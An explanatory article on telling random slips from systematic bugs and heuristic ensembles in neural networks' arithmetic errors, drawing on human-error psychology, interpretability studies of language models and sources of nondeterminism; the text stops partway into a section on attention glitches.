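# Telling random slips from wrong procedures in neural network errors

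## Slips, bugs and collections of heuristics

Error analysis is the study of a system's wrong answers to learn how it produces answers in general. Teachers use it on homework, and psychologists use it on everyday absent-mindedness. Machine learning researchers now use it on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that training on examples gradually adjusts. Nobody writes down the steps a trained network uses to add two numbers, so nobody can look them up. If the network adds correctly nine times in ten, the one wrong answer may be better evidence about those steps than the nine correct ones.

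### One sum and three ways to get it wrong

The usual school method for adding 367 and 405 is to write one number under the other and add the columns from right to left. In the units column, 7 and 5 make 12, so you write 2 and carry 1. In the tens column, 6, 0 and the carried 1 make 7. In the hundreds column, 3 and 4 make 7, so the answer is 772.

Now suppose that three systems all answer 762.

One of them uses exactly this method but this time fails to add the carried 1 to the tens column. If given the same sum again, it will very probably answer 772.

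Another uses a slightly different method, in which it carries correctly unless the receiving column contains a zero, and then drops the carry. It will answer 762 again tomorrow, and it will answer 545 instead of 555 for 248 + 307.

The remaining system has no column method at all, only a stock of separate rules for familiar combinations. Some rules fix the last digit: a 7 and a 5 at the end give a 2 at the end. Others fix the rough size: a number in the 360s plus a number just over 400 lands in the 760s. A few more push the result up to the next ten when one of the last digits is an 8 or a 9 and the other is large enough to need it. No rule does this for 7 and 5, so out comes 762. (The stock is not a bad one. If you add each number from 360 to 369 to each number from 400 to 409, these rules get 85 of the hundred sums right.)

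| Sum | Right answer | School method, one carry lost | Never carries into a zero | Stock of narrow rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 367 + 405 | 772 | 762 | 762 | 762 |
| 248 + 307 | 555 | 555 | 545 | 555 |
| 367 + 415 | 782 | 782 | 782 | 772 |

Someone who marked only the top row could not tell these systems apart.

A *procedure* is a finite set of steps that gives an answer for every input of a task, as column addition does for any two whole numbers. A *slip* is a failure to perform a step of a procedure that the system otherwise follows, like the lost carry. A *bug* is a fault in the procedure itself. It gives the same kind of wrong answer whenever the input contains its *trigger*, the feature that sets it off (here, a carry into a column containing a zero). A *heuristic ensemble* is a collection of many narrow rules, each valid for some inputs, whose combined output is usually right but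 follows no single general procedure.

A procedure with a bug is still a procedure. The zero-skipping system gets from any two whole numbers to an answer by fixed steps, although they differ slightly from the steps of addition. The line between a procedure and an ensemble is less sharp. A network always outputs something, so an ensemble inside a network also has an answer for every input, and someone could write out all its rules as one enormous procedure. The important difference is generality. Column addition uses the same few steps on numbers of any length, whereas an ensemble needs new rules to cover new ranges.

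### Where the distinction comes from

The word "slip" comes from psychology. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. For example, people forget to put water in the coffee maker, or they set out for the fish shop, which is on nearly the same route as home, and go home instead. In Norman's account, an intention activates smaller units, each of which controls one part of the action and fires when its conditions hold. A slip happens when a unit loses its activation too early or another unit fires instead, so people skip, repeat or reorder steps. Norman excluded errors in choosing the goal, so carrying out a wrong decision perfectly does not count as a slip.

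James Reason, a British psychologist, called those other errors mistakes. His 1990 definitions, reproduced in the University of New Mexico's *The “Science” of Human Error*, describe slips and lapses as failures to carry out or remember a planned series of actions, whether or not the plan was good. Mistakes are failures of judgement in choosing a goal or the means to reach it, even when every action goes to plan. Reason's later chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives the medical examples of a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, which is a slip, and one who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney trouble, which is a mistake even if the arithmetic is careful.

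The same chapter rejects the popular belief that errors, including slips, are random, because the same situations keep producing the same errors in different people. The driver without fish went wrong at the point where the unusual route left the habitual one. So a slip is not the same as a chance event, and a network may well slip more on some inputs than on others.

Bugs have a separate history in the study of children's arithmetic. During the 1970s, a group at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman was trying to build a computer tutor that could work out what a pupil had misunderstood. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) noted in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* that teachers commonly assume pupils get sums wrong because they carry out the steps erratically. The group had come to think nearly the opposite, that pupils follow procedures very well but the procedures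 are often wrong. One pupil added 328 and 917 and got 1345, which is 100 too many. He had correctly carried a 1 from the units to the tens, but then added the same 1 again in the hundreds. A child who counts carries on his fingers and forgets to fold them back would make this mistake. It doesn't affect sums such as 41 + 9 or 216 + 13, so his homework also contains right answers.

Another pupil wrote down the carry digit and threw away the units digit whenever a column came to ten or more. For 2975 + 1828 he answered 3191 instead of 4803. From the right, his columns came to 13, 9, 17 and 3, and he wrote 1, 9, 1 and 3. His teacher believed for a good part of the school year that his errors were random, and the researchers thought so too at first. The addition came from a word problem and he had worked on scratch paper, so his teacher saw only the final number and concluded that he had trouble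 with word problems too. The same fault turned up in his multiplication. But he got 17 + 8 right, possibly by counting on his fingers, so he had at least two ways of adding, only one of which had the bug.

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, drew on thousands of pupils' subtraction tests, which their group had analysed with a diagnostic program named BUGGY and its successor. They called something a bug only if it predicted which problems a pupil would get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers, over a whole test. A pupil who answers 179 to 207 − 128 (the correct answer is 79) may have a bug in borrowing. To borrow across a zero correctly, you turn the zero into a 9 and take 1 from the digit to its left. This pupil may be changing the zero but leaving the 2 as it is. Brown and VanLehn accepted that pupils also make unsystematic errors, which they took to be slips in Norman's sense.

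They also theorized that bugs arise when a pupil who lacks part of the method gets stuck and improvises. The same gap can lead to different faulty procedures. For example, a pupil who doesn't know when to borrow might respond to a column with the smaller digit on top by leaving a blank, giving up on the problem, taking the smaller digit from the larger, or writing zero.

All of this needs some adjustment to apply to networks. Norman's definition rests on intention, and people can often report that something came out differently from what they meant. Networks give no comparable report, or at least none that an observer has good reason to trust. The definition of a slip above therefore refers to a procedure that the system *otherwise follows*. Anyone who attributes an error to a slip has to show, from the rest of the system's behaviour or from its internals, that the system has such a procedure.

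### How a language model produces an answer

Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, which are networks that continue a text. They work on *tokens*, pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In Meta's Llama3-8B, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so the model receives 367 as one item, without separate digits to line up in columns.

The model writes from left to right, one token at a time. Wollowski (2024) explains in *Large Language Models* that each new token joins the text from which the model produces the next one. This order is poorly suited to column addition because, when an answer takes up several tokens, the model has to write the leading digits before it has written the digits that determine whether there is a carry.

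At each position the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The *temperature* $T$ controls how much chance enters when the program picks a token. In the notation of the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, a token $w$ with score $s(w)$ has the probability

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

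If "772" has a score of 2, "762" has a score of 1 and no other token can be chosen, the program picks "772", the right answer, 73% of the time at a temperature of 1. It does so 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 62% of the time at 2. By convention, a temperature of zero means the program always picks the most probable token.

*Chain of thought* is the working a model writes out before its final answer. Because the working becomes part of the text, later tokens can build on it, and an early wrong digit can make everything after it wrong. *Attention* is the part of the network that brings information from earlier positions in the text to the position where the model is about to write. For example, to complete "226 − 68 =", it has to bring over the two numbers and the minus sign.

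In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that four language models, including Llama3-8B, use to do simple arithmetic. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different sum and measured how far the answer shifted. Only a few attention components mattered, and each copied information from a single position to the end of the prompt. The answer formed in the neurons of the middle and later layers. A neuron is a single unit whose activity rises when the input fits some pattern. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce correct answers.

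Most of those neurons follow narrow rules. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens for numbers in that range. It cannot single out 158, the answer to 226 − 68, but other neurons respond to other patterns, and their small contributions together give 158 the highest score. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to some recognisable type of rule, and called the whole collection a "bag of heuristics". It is the best-documented example of a heuristic ensemble in a language model, but they searched for the mechanism using only arithmetic problems that the models got right, with one-token answers and no written working. The same model may use a quite different method when it works through a long addition digit by digit in a chain of thought.

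### What hangs on the answer

If a system's errors are slips, it needs to be more reliable. It can run the sum several times and compare the answers, or check each step. Norman took a similar approach with people. His later paper *Design rules based on analyses of human error* looks for ways to design equipment that make slips rarer, since there is little point in teaching people what they already know. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tried something similar with networks in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a quantity from a network's internal activity, on three-digit additions. The probes could recover the correct sum even where the model's output was wrong, and related detectors distinguished right outputs from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy. Having the model redo the steps that a detector had flagged improved its results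 on longer problems. These results seem consistent with slips, but a probe shows only that the correct sum can be extracted from the network's activity, and the network may never have computed it.

Fixing a bug requires correcting the method, because repeating the problem produces the same wrong answer. The zero-skipping system will answer 545 to 248 + 307 a hundred times out of a hundred, which will falsely reassure anyone who takes agreement as a sign of correctness.

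Models may still fail when they are given the method. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models two starting numbers and a complete list of arithmetic steps to perform on them. On average, the models got 63% of the answers right when the list had 5 steps and 20% when it had 95. These were failures to carry out the method, but they were not necessarily all slips. The models often skipped steps or gave no answer, and a fixed habit of stopping early on long lists would be a bug in how a model follows lists, even if the list was correct.

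It is hard to predict how well a heuristic ensemble will handle new kinds of input. A system that runs column addition with occasional slips will make more errors on ten-digit numbers than on three-digit ones, because there are more columns in which to lose a carry. But it uses the same steps for both, so we can roughly estimate how often it will fail. We can't do the same for an ensemble from a high score on three-digit sums, because it may or may not have rules for longer numbers.

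Some errors are hard to classify as slips or bugs. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that counts the r's in "strawberry" by listing letters and keeping a running total. The working is correct throughout, but the model's final answer is 6 when the working has a length of 20 and 8 when it has a length of 30. This looks like a slip, because only the last step is wrong. But the answer rises as the working gets longer, and the proposed explanation is that the model reads off the wrong count at the end, which is how a bug would behave.

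In that example, the observer could read the system's working. Often an observer has only a list of problems and the system's answers. How can one tell from the right and wrong answers alone whether the system is running a correct procedure with slips, a procedure with a bug, or a collection of heuristics?

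## Why scattered errors do not rule out a general algorithm

A language model can have a general method for addition and still make errors with no obvious pattern. Suppose that a model gets four out of ten long additions right, and nobody can find anything that the other six have in common. They include large and small numbers, and sums with many carries and with few. Someone might naturally conclude that the model can't add, assuming that if it had learned a method, it would either get everything right or go wrong in a regular way, as pupils do when they follow a faulty procedure.

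Errors show *scatter* when they fall on inputs of all kinds, with no pattern visible to the observer. The argument from scatter goes like this:

1. A system that runs a general algorithm for a task either makes no errors or makes them in a pattern.
2. This network makes errors without a pattern.
3. So this network runs no general algorithm for the task.

"General algorithm" means the same here as "procedure", so a method with a bug counts as one too.

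The first premise is true of procedures on paper. The steps of column addition give the right answer to every sum, and a version with a bug gives wrong answers only where its trigger occurs. But a network, like a pupil, has to carry out the steps, and may do so unreliably. Nikankin and colleagues, who argue that language models do arithmetic by heuristics, contrast the imperfect accuracy of Llama3-8B with "the theoretical robustness of a genuine algorithmic approach". That robustness is only theoretical, because a pupil who has mastered column addition but sometimes loses concentration does not have it, and his errors may have no pattern either.

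The premise would be true by definition if a system counted as running an algorithm only if it gave the algorithm's answer every time. Under that definition, a single wrong answer of any kind would prove that the network doesn't run column addition, whether or not its errors were scattered, and hardly anybody would ever have used column addition either.

The second premise has a different weakness. Whether errors look scattered depends on which patterns the observer has looked for. The pupil who threw away the units digit made errors that followed a pattern, but his teacher didn't see it. The argument requires that no pattern exists, and an observer can usually say only that nobody has found one yet.

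### Noise in a sound computation

There is some evidence that a network can have a sound method with an unreliable part. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B, a small language model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Because the model writes the leading digit first, it has to anticipate each carry. Wen and colleagues propose that it does this by estimating a continuous quantity, the *carry potential* $\Phi$:

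$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ is the total in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is $\Phi$ rounded down to a whole number.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so for the hundreds column $\Phi$ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. In 163 + 263 + 173, the totals are 19 and 9, so $\Phi$ is 1.99. The carry is still 1, but a slight overestimate of $\Phi$ would make it 2, and the answer would be 699 instead of 599.

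The researchers treated the model's estimate as the true $\Phi$ plus normally distributed noise. A standard deviation of about 0.05 best fit the errors. With that much noise, the model would almost never get the hundreds digit wrong in the first sum, but would get it wrong about 42% of the time in the second. The real errors matched this pattern fairly well ($R^2 = 0.80$). Off-by-one errors were common where $\Phi$ was close to a whole number and rare where it was halfway between two whole numbers.

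They also pushed the network's internal activity towards a higher carry, which raised the digit it wrote, and cases near a threshold needed a smaller push. In another test, they used probes to read the column total and the carry from the network's activity, then calculated the digit from the two readings. The result was right 86.7% of the time. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while substituting the true column total raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry estimate seems to be the less reliable of the two. Wen and colleagues have not traced the whole computation through the network, but if they are right, Qwen3-4B has a valid way of adding and performs one step of it imprecisely. That would make the first premise false. Their result also illustrates the problem with the second premise, since the errors would look scattered to anyone who hadn't thought to calculate $\Phi$.

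Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, apply a similar idea to many tasks, including list reversal, multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They assume that a real network does the same computation as an ideal network that solves the task perfectly, but with slightly wrong parameters. At each step, the real network's attention takes in a little irrelevant text. These small errors add up, and the network writes a wrong token when their total crosses a threshold. They tested the idea on three models with about 200,000 prompts, and for most tasks it predicted how accuracy fell as the tasks got longer. For some tasks the prompt spelled out the algorithm, so the models can't have failed because they weren't given one. They may still have failed to follow it, as the models that Panda and colleagues tested often did.

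### Why scatter does not show slips either

Errors that look random also don't prove that the network has the right method and only needs to become more reliable, because they may not be slips.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) deals with the same kind of task as Wen and colleagues, adding several numbers at once, but attributes the failures to a fixed shortcut in which language models anticipate a carry by looking just one column to the right. The shortcut works when that column settles the carry, but can fail when the carry depends on columns further right, as in 163 + 263 + 173, where the tens digits add up to 19 and the units determine whether the hundreds column receives 1 or 2. A model that always looks one column ahead is consistently following a wrong procedure, yet many of its errors would occur on the same sums as errors from a noisy carry estimate.

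The two explanations predict different errors for some sums. If the next column adds up to exactly 20, the carry is 2 regardless of the columns further right, so the shortcut gives the correct carry. But $\Phi$ may then be only just above 2, and a noisy estimate of it could easily fall below 2. An observer would have to look at those sums in particular to notice the difference.

### Three adders with the same score

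The usual statistics can fail completely, as this invented example shows. Three systems add pairs of ten-digit numbers. Every digit is random, and leading zeros are allowed, so each column is equally likely to contain any of the 100 possible pairs of digits.

Adder A uses ordinary column addition, but in each column it has a 0.09 probability of writing a wrong digit. These errors are random each time, even if A has seen the sum before.

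Adder B has a bug that drops the carry whenever the two digits in a column add up to exactly 10. Nine of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 10, from 1 and 9 through 9 and 1.

Adder C has a separate set of rules for each column instead of a column method. Each set should have one rule for each pair of digits, but nine rules are missing from each set, and no pair is missing from more than one set. C therefore has 910 of the 1,000 rules it needs. Where it lacks a rule, it writes a wrong digit, though it always gets the carry right.

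For example, 4,071,836,295 + 2,350,217,488 is 6,422,053,783. B answers 6,421,053,783 because it fails to carry the 1 from the column with an 8 and a 2. A could give the same answer by miswriting the fourth digit from the left. C could too, if it had no rule for a 1 and a 0 in that column.

For each adder, a column causes an error with a probability of 0.09, independently of the other columns. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

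$$0.91^{10} \approx 0.39$$

All three get about 39% of ten-digit sums right, 62% of five-digit sums and 91% of one-digit sums, so a graph of accuracy against length wouldn't distinguish them. Counting the columns that caused errors wouldn't either, because in all three cases 63% of the failed ten-digit sums have exactly one such column.

Suppose networks A, B and C all make scattered errors. A runs the right procedure but sometimes slips, B runs a wrong procedure perfectly, and C runs no general procedure. Concluding from the scatter that a network has no algorithm would be right for C but wrong for A and B, while attributing the errors to slips would be right only for A.

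### Tests that separate them

The simplest test is to repeat the sums that an adder got wrong. A still has a 61% chance of failing each one, while B and C always fail again. If ten failed sums all fail a second time, A is a poor explanation, because that would happen to A less than 1% of the time.

You could identify B by giving it only sums in which no column adds up to 10. B gets all of them right, while A still fails 61% of the time and C fails 61% to 65% of the time, depending on which rules it lacks. This test works only if you have already thought of columns that add up to 10. If you sort sums by the size of the numbers, or by whether they are odd or even, B's errors are likely to remain scattered.

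Another test is to move every pair of digits in a failed sum one column to the left, and the leftmost pair to the right-hand end. B fails again, because a 2 and an 8 still add up to 10 in their new column. C now has a rule for each pair that lacked one, but it fails 59% of the time because other pairs may have moved into columns where it has no rule for them.

| Test | A: random miswriting | B: drops the carry from a 10 | C: missing rules |
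|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit sums, right | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Five-digit sums, right | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Failed sums repeated, wrong again | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Sums with no column adding up to 10, wrong | 61% | 0% | 61–65% |
| Failed sums with the pairs moved, wrong again | 61% | 100% | 59% |

Telling A, B and C apart takes at least two of these tests. Repeating the sums does not separate B from C, and moving the pairs hardly separates A from C.

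Real networks can also be harder to classify than those in the table. The repeat test identifies A only because A's errors vary from one attempt to the next. A network that does exactly the same calculation whenever it receives the same sum will repeat any error it makes on that sum, even if the error comes from noise that varies haphazardly from one sum to another.

Real models make errors somewhat like B's. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. One common error was to drop the carry from a column that added up to 10, or to carry from a column that added up to 9. The models did not do this every time. Their failures looked largely like independent chance events, with a fixed probability at each borderline column. So the errors had a specific trigger, as B's do, but also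 an element of chance, as A's do.

### The evidence for a bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues identified their "bag of heuristics" from the activity of individual neurons on sums that the models got right, not from scattered errors. To check that these neurons mattered, they took 100 sums to which each type of rule applied and 100 to which it didn't, and set the activity of all the neurons for that type to zero. Accuracy on the sums to which the rule applied fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and accuracy on the other sums fell by less.

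For each sum, they then used only the two numbers and the correct answer to work out which rules should apply, and disabled neurons that followed those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons that followed other rules. They repeated the experiment on Pythia-6.9B, whose developers had published copies saved during training. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought its accuracy close to zero at every stage they examined.

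These experiments would have worked just as well on models that never made a mistake. Errors matter to the argument only when Nikankin and colleagues ask why Llama3-8B, which got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right, fails on the rest. They compared 50 failures with 50 correct answers to see whether the failed problems had too few relevant rules, which would make the model similar to adder C. The failures had more relevant neurons on average, but these neurons raised the score of the right answer slightly less in total. The model seems to fail because its rules give the right answer too little support, even when there are plenty of them. An ensemble like this is harder to distinguish from a noisy procedure than C is, because in both the ensemble and the noisy procedure a small change in some internal quantity can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

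Finding narrow neurons also does not rule out a general algorithm. A network that used column addition would still need parts that respond to a 7 and a 5 in the units column, and each part, viewed alone, would seem to follow a narrow rule. Ruling out a general procedure would require showing that the parts do not combine into one.

### Replies from other accounts of arithmetic

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) made the most direct challenge in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, and Llama3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama3-8B. They concluded that all three add by a general method called the Clock algorithm.

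In this account, the network represents a number as a position on a line and on four dials, which make a full turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. It adds by turning the dials. On the dial for 10, the number 7 is seven tenths of a turn. Adding 5 turns it another five tenths, which takes it past the top to 2, the last digit of 12. The other dials and the line help determine the rest of the answer. Nine coordinates describe a number, one for the line and two for each dial. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activity for the first number with a reconstruction from these nine coordinates, the reconstruction had up to 86% as much effect on the answer as the original activity.

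Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine exactly how the network combines the dials for two numbers into the dials for their sum. Their evidence was also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which they think probably uses a modified method. They based their main analysis on GPT-J, while Nikankin and colleagues based theirs on Llama3-8B, so each group may be right about the model it studied most closely. Kantamneni and Tegmark also acknowledge that the Clock algorithm could be one of several methods in the same network.

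Kantamneni and Tegmark also ask why GPT-J still makes mistakes if it has an algorithm. GPT-J got 19.5% of sums of numbers below 100 wrong. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Lost carries don't seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low. A carry can be lost only if the units digits add up to 10 or more, and such sums were not significantly more common among these errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore suspect the last stage, in which the network converts the dials into scores for possible answers. Those scores tend to rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. If they are correct, GPT-J runs a general algorithm and makes errors when reading out the result. The first premise of the argument from scatter would allow this only if the errors had a pattern, which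 they do, at least in part.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, suggest that the heuristics may be parts of a more orderly method. They looked for groups of neurons that each handle one digit position. To test the units group, they gave a model 347 + 231 (= 578) but replaced that group's activity with its activity on 261 + 512 (= 773). If the group controls only the units, the model should now answer 573. In Llama3-8B, such swaps produced the expected mixed answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The result is striking because Llama3-8B receives 347 as a single token and must produce the whole answer in one step.

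Neurons much like those in the bag of heuristics also appeared in a small follow-up. A neuron that responded to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and one that responded to even results belonged to the units group. Each would count as a narrow rule by itself, but both could also be parts of a method that works digit by digit.

The main difficulty is the carry. Baeumel and colleagues used sums without carries in their main experiments, which therefore tested only part of column addition. When they replaced the units activity in 347 + 231 with the activity from 347 + 415, in which 7 and 5 produce a carry, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The units digit changed, but no carry reached the tens. Some other part of the network presumably handles carries, but they have not found it. Their groups of neurons are also very large, averaging about 60% of a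 layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5%.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites other evidence for heuristics, from experiments in which models failed systematically when digits were swapped or replaced with unfamiliar symbols. This is stronger evidence than scattered errors, because column addition works the same way whichever symbols stand for the digits. But a model could still have a sound method for adding and fail to connect it to the new symbols.

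The dispute was still open in mid-2026. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists several explanations besides heuristic neurons: symbolic pattern matching, separate pathways for rough size and exact digits, and geometric methods such as the dials. More than one of these may be true. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that a combination of heuristics explained the models' comparisons better than the alternatives it considered, but says the same model may also do exact calculations.

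A model might even switch between methods. Raju and Netrapalli's theory failed completely in one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. They suspected the model used different algorithms for different lengths. They wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split each number into digits and process them by fixed steps. With this prompt, its accuracy followed the predicted curve.

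## What counts as random in a deterministic network

At a temperature of zero, a language model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time if nothing else varies. Someone could object that such a model cannot slip, because it lacks the element of chance that made Adder A miswrite digits. The network's weights and input determine its wrong answers as strictly as its right ones, so on this view every wrong answer is part of the procedure and therefore a bug.

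When people call a network's errors random, they may mean any of three things, none of which requires an event that nothing determines. The objection assumes that a slip does require such an event.

### Seeds, servers and fixed errors

They may mean the chance involved in choosing tokens at any temperature above zero. The program makes these choices with a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a sequence with no obvious pattern. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that the output becomes fully reproducible once someone fixes the generator's state, the model, the prompt and the numerical environment. Adder A would be just as reproducible if it ran on an ordinary computer with a known seed, but it would be strange to say that its errors were therefore no longer slips.

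"Random" may also mean variation from numerical and serving conditions, which can change an answer even at temperature zero. Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010.

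Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests a machine handles together). With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. In one example, two answers to the same question were identical until the model chose "know" in one and "have" in the other. In the first, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. In a long chain of thought, a single changed word can lead to a different final answer.

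*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes varying outputs at temperature zero to batch size. The software splits up its additions differently when more requests arrive together, and users cannot control how busy a server is. The paper rejects the popular explanation that processor cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time. The lab requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

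Widely used software now includes such routines, but they do not always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic if the same prompt and initial sampler state always produce bit-for-bit identical token scores. They tested the deterministic modes of two popular programs for running models. vLLM's passed every test with Llama3.1-8B, but with Gemma3-4B and one of vLLM's attention routines, only 193 of 296 pairs of scores matched when the batch changed, compared with 70 in the ordinary mode. (A small difference in scores need not change which token scores highest.) Deterministic modes are also slower, and *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this may be why people use them mainly for debugging and verification. Anyone who repeats a prompt through a commercial service at temperature zero can therefore expect some variation of this kind.

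Finally, people may mean errors that always recur on the same prompt but that no task-relevant feature predicts. The objection overlooks this possibility.

### An adder whose slips repeat

A *hash function* turns any text into a number. It always gives the same number for the same text, but changing a single letter gives an unrelated number.

Suppose adder D uses column addition. Before it writes each digit, it hashes the whole prompt and the column's position to a number from 0 to 99. If the number is below 9, D writes a wrong digit. So D miswrites 9% of digits and gets 39% of ten-digit sums right, like adders A, B and C.

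If D fails a sum, repeating the identical prompt a hundred times gives the same wrong answer every time. If you add "please" before the sum, all the hashes change, and D has a 61% chance of failing, the same as for a sum it has never seen. A column that went wrong before has only a 9% chance of going wrong again. Adding "please" doesn't change the answers from B and C, whose errors come from dropped carries and missing rules.

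D's errors involve no chance. But D otherwise follows column addition, and nothing about the two numbers that matters for adding them predicts where it will go wrong. Over many different sums, its errors look just like A's, so if A's errors are slips, D's are too.

Repeating an identical prompt would have put D in the same group as B and C. To detect causes that stay the same from run to run, you have to vary something else:

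| Possible source of the error | What to vary | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in choosing tokens | The seed, at a temperature above zero | The prompt and the serving conditions |
| Numerical and serving conditions | The batch size or the processor, at temperature zero | The prompt |
| Details of the prompt that do not matter to the task | An irrelevant word, at temperature zero | The sum and the serving conditions |

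An error that disappears under one of these changes depended at least partly on what you varied. Changing a word requires care, because a word that looks irrelevant may lead the model to use a different method, as "addition" perhaps did when Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several small changes are therefore better than one large one. D is an extreme case. In a real network, similar prompts often produce similar internal activity, so an error may survive some changes of wording and not others.

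### Where noise inside a network could come from

Real networks are not known to compute hashes of their prompts, but two features of their design could have a similar effect.

One is that attention leaks. To continue a sum, the network has to bring the right digit to the position where it is about to write. It does so in four steps:

1. It computes a list of numbers, the *query*, for the current position, and another list, the *key*, for each token it can draw on.
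2. It compares the query with each key, which gives each token a score.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the same kind of formula that turns token scores into probabilities.
4. It multiplies the information from each token by that token's weight and adds up the results.

The formula never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so a little of every token gets into the result. Suppose the right digit scores 5 points higher than every other token. It gets 91% of the weight if there are 16 tokens, 60% if there are 100, and 13% if there are 1,000. In a long sum, most of the other tokens are also digits. Their keys may be similar to the right digit's key, in which case they score higher and take even more of the weight. The other tokens' contribution depends on which digits are in the prompt and where they are. It is the same every time for a given prompt, but it has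 nothing to do with the column the network is adding.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this dilution is unavoidable in long enough texts. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, and $\theta$ is a temperature inside the attention formula (separate from the one for choosing tokens), then no weight among $n$ tokens can be larger than

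$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}$$

The scores in a transformer, the network design behind most language models, cannot grow without limit, so every weight must eventually shrink towards zero as the text gets longer. In a test of Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, on about 4,000 tokens of computer code, $\delta$ averaged 5.7 across the model's attention heads, the units that each compute their own weights. At $\theta = 1$, a head with that value can put at most about 7% of its weight on any one token. But the highest value was 14.8, which would let a head put over 99% of its weight on one token.

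Raju and Netrapalli's threshold model of accumulated attention error starts from this kind of imprecision. In their theory, the input and the position in the output determine the error. They treat it as random only across inputs, and D's errors are random in the same sense.

The other possible source is interference between features. A network represents a feature, such as "this column receives a carry", as a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions. If it represents more features than the space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. A later part of the network reads a feature by measuring the activity along its direction, so it also picks up a little of any other feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it.

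For example, suppose three other features each point at an angle of 80° to the carry feature. Each adds cos 80°, or about 0.17, to the carry reading when active at full strength. If the network treats any reading above 0.5 as a carry, one or two of these features won't cause an error. All three together give 0.52, and the network carries when it should not. The three features might be a leading 4, a question mark and the word "please". The error would return whenever they occurred together, and taking out the "please" would remove it. Interference like this might explain the noisy carries in Qwen3-4B, but that is only a guess.

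### Attention glitches

Some of the best evidence that attention can fail in this scattered way comes from a task so simple that little else could go wrong. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, trained transformers to remember a single bit. Each string is a series of instructions to write, ignore or read, each followed by a 0 or a 1. After "read", the model must give the bit that followed the latest "write". For "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the answer is 1.

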